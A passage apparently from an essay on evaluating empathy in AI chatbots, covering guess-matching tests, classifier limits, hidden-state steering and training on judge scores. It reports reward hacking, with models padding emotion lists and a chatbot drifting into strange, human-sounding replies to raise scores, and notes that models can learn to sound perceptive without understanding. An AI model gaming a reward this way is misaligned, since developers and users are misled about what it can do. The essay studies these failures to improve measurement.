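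Since the researchers invented the writers' beliefs, they should also check the system's guesses against real people's own reports, as in studies of empathic accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 replies make a guess specific enough to check, and 22 of these match the person's report. If guessing the most common thought for that kind of event for everyone would have been right in 19 of the same 40 cases, the system has gained little by reading the individual messages.

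A system can have a low matching rate even when its replies are good. "What went through your mind when he rang?" suits both women and may be the best reply to either. Researchers should count such questions separately, supply an answer, and test the system's next reply. A system with a high rate may have learned only that people who run for the phone are hopeful. If it relies on the woman's belief, its replies should also fit when a different detail reveals the same belief, such as her having kept the evening free for him.

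Existing classifiers may not be able to replace human readers, though they would be cheaper. For *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) wrote 16 pairs of replies that were about equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. A classifier trained on EPITOME's labels for interpretations didn't reliably score the more specific reply higher. With so few pairs, the test may have missed a weak ability. Human readers can fail too. Six volunteers judging which of two replies was warmer gave the expected answer 23 times out of 42, about what guessing would produce.

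This also limits what researchers can learn by altering a model's internal states. Jisun found directions in three models' hidden states that corresponded to emotional reactions and to interpretations. Adding the emotional reactions direction while the models wrote raised the classifier's score for emotional reactions by 0.29 points out of 2 in one model, and by 0.11 and 0.05 in the others. Adding the interpretations direction changed the text but not the score for interpretations. Jisun doesn't conclude that it had no effect on expressed understanding, because the classifier might have missed an effect.

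### Training on the score

A score that is a tolerable measure of one system can become a bad one when developers train a system to raise it, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. Suppose a judge gives generic sympathy 4 out of 5, a specific guess 5 if it is right, and a specific guess 2 if it is wrong. Guessing pays only if the system is right more than two thirds of the time:

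5 × p + 2 × (1 − p) > 4, so p > 2/3

A system that is right 60% of the time would average 3.8 by guessing, so training would steer it towards generic sympathy. If the judge can't tell a right guess from a wrong one, training doesn't reward better guesses.

Systems have exploited such scores in several projects. *AffectGPT-R1* (2025) describes training a model to name the emotions people express. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words because naming more emotions raised the chance of matching the correct ones. The researchers had to add a penalty for length.

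In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot partly on whether its replies sounded human. They first used general-purpose language models as judges, and the reward kept rising while the chatbot's output became strange. They then trained their own judges, but a judge given only the reply gave high scores to human-sounding replies even when they made no sense in the conversation. As part of the fix, the team trained the judge on conversations whose last user message came from a different conversation, so that its score had to depend on whether the reply fitted. This resembles the psychiatrists' swapped profiles, except that the swap helps to build the measure instead of checking it.

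Researchers can also try to reward understanding. *PERM* (2026) has a system write an analysis of the user before its reply. Judge models score how well the analysis captures the user's point of view, how well the reply expresses empathy, and whether the user would feel understood. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of about 0.25, so warm wording can't make up for a bad analysis. This works only if the judge models give a bad analysis a low score, which they have to do without a report from the user.

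*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4o's average grade for the model's replies to mental-health questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 35% to 29%, and its score on a test of honesty under pressure fell from 0.26 to 0.20. This was one training run, and the honesty test had only 125 items, so the drop in that score amounts to seven or eight answers.

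We learn more about the score itself from their other experiment, in which they trained three models on 15,870 ordinary conversations and trained fresh copies on the same conversations with the assistant's side rewritten to sound warm. The rewriting instructions were to change only the style of communication.

| Model | Original | Trained on ordinary replies | Trained on warm replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
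| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Warm rewriting raised scores by about one point out of five in each model. Some of that gain could reflect better inference, since the instructions also called for empathy specific to the user's situation. But a prompt alone produced similar gains, and it can't have given the model much new information about people. GPT-4o-mini scored 3.67 when told to avoid emotional language and 4.73 when told to be deeply compassionate.

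The copies trained on ordinary replies are a control. Llama's accuracy on maths problems fell from 39% to 25% after training on ordinary replies but was 41% after training on warm ones. Without the control, a reader might blame empathy training for a drop in performance when the conversations chosen for training caused it.

Researchers can check whether training has improved more than wording by running the matched-message test before and after it, with new messages that weren't used in the training. If the share of replies labelled as perspective-taking rises from 92% to 98% but readers still match only 60%, the system has learned to sound more perceptive. If matching rises to 75%, the specific share has gone from 20% to 50%, which better wording alone wouldn't explain. The messages should stay unpublished, because Hu and colleagues warn that companies may keep updating their models on new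 test items, making the models look more sophisticated without changing how they reach their answers.
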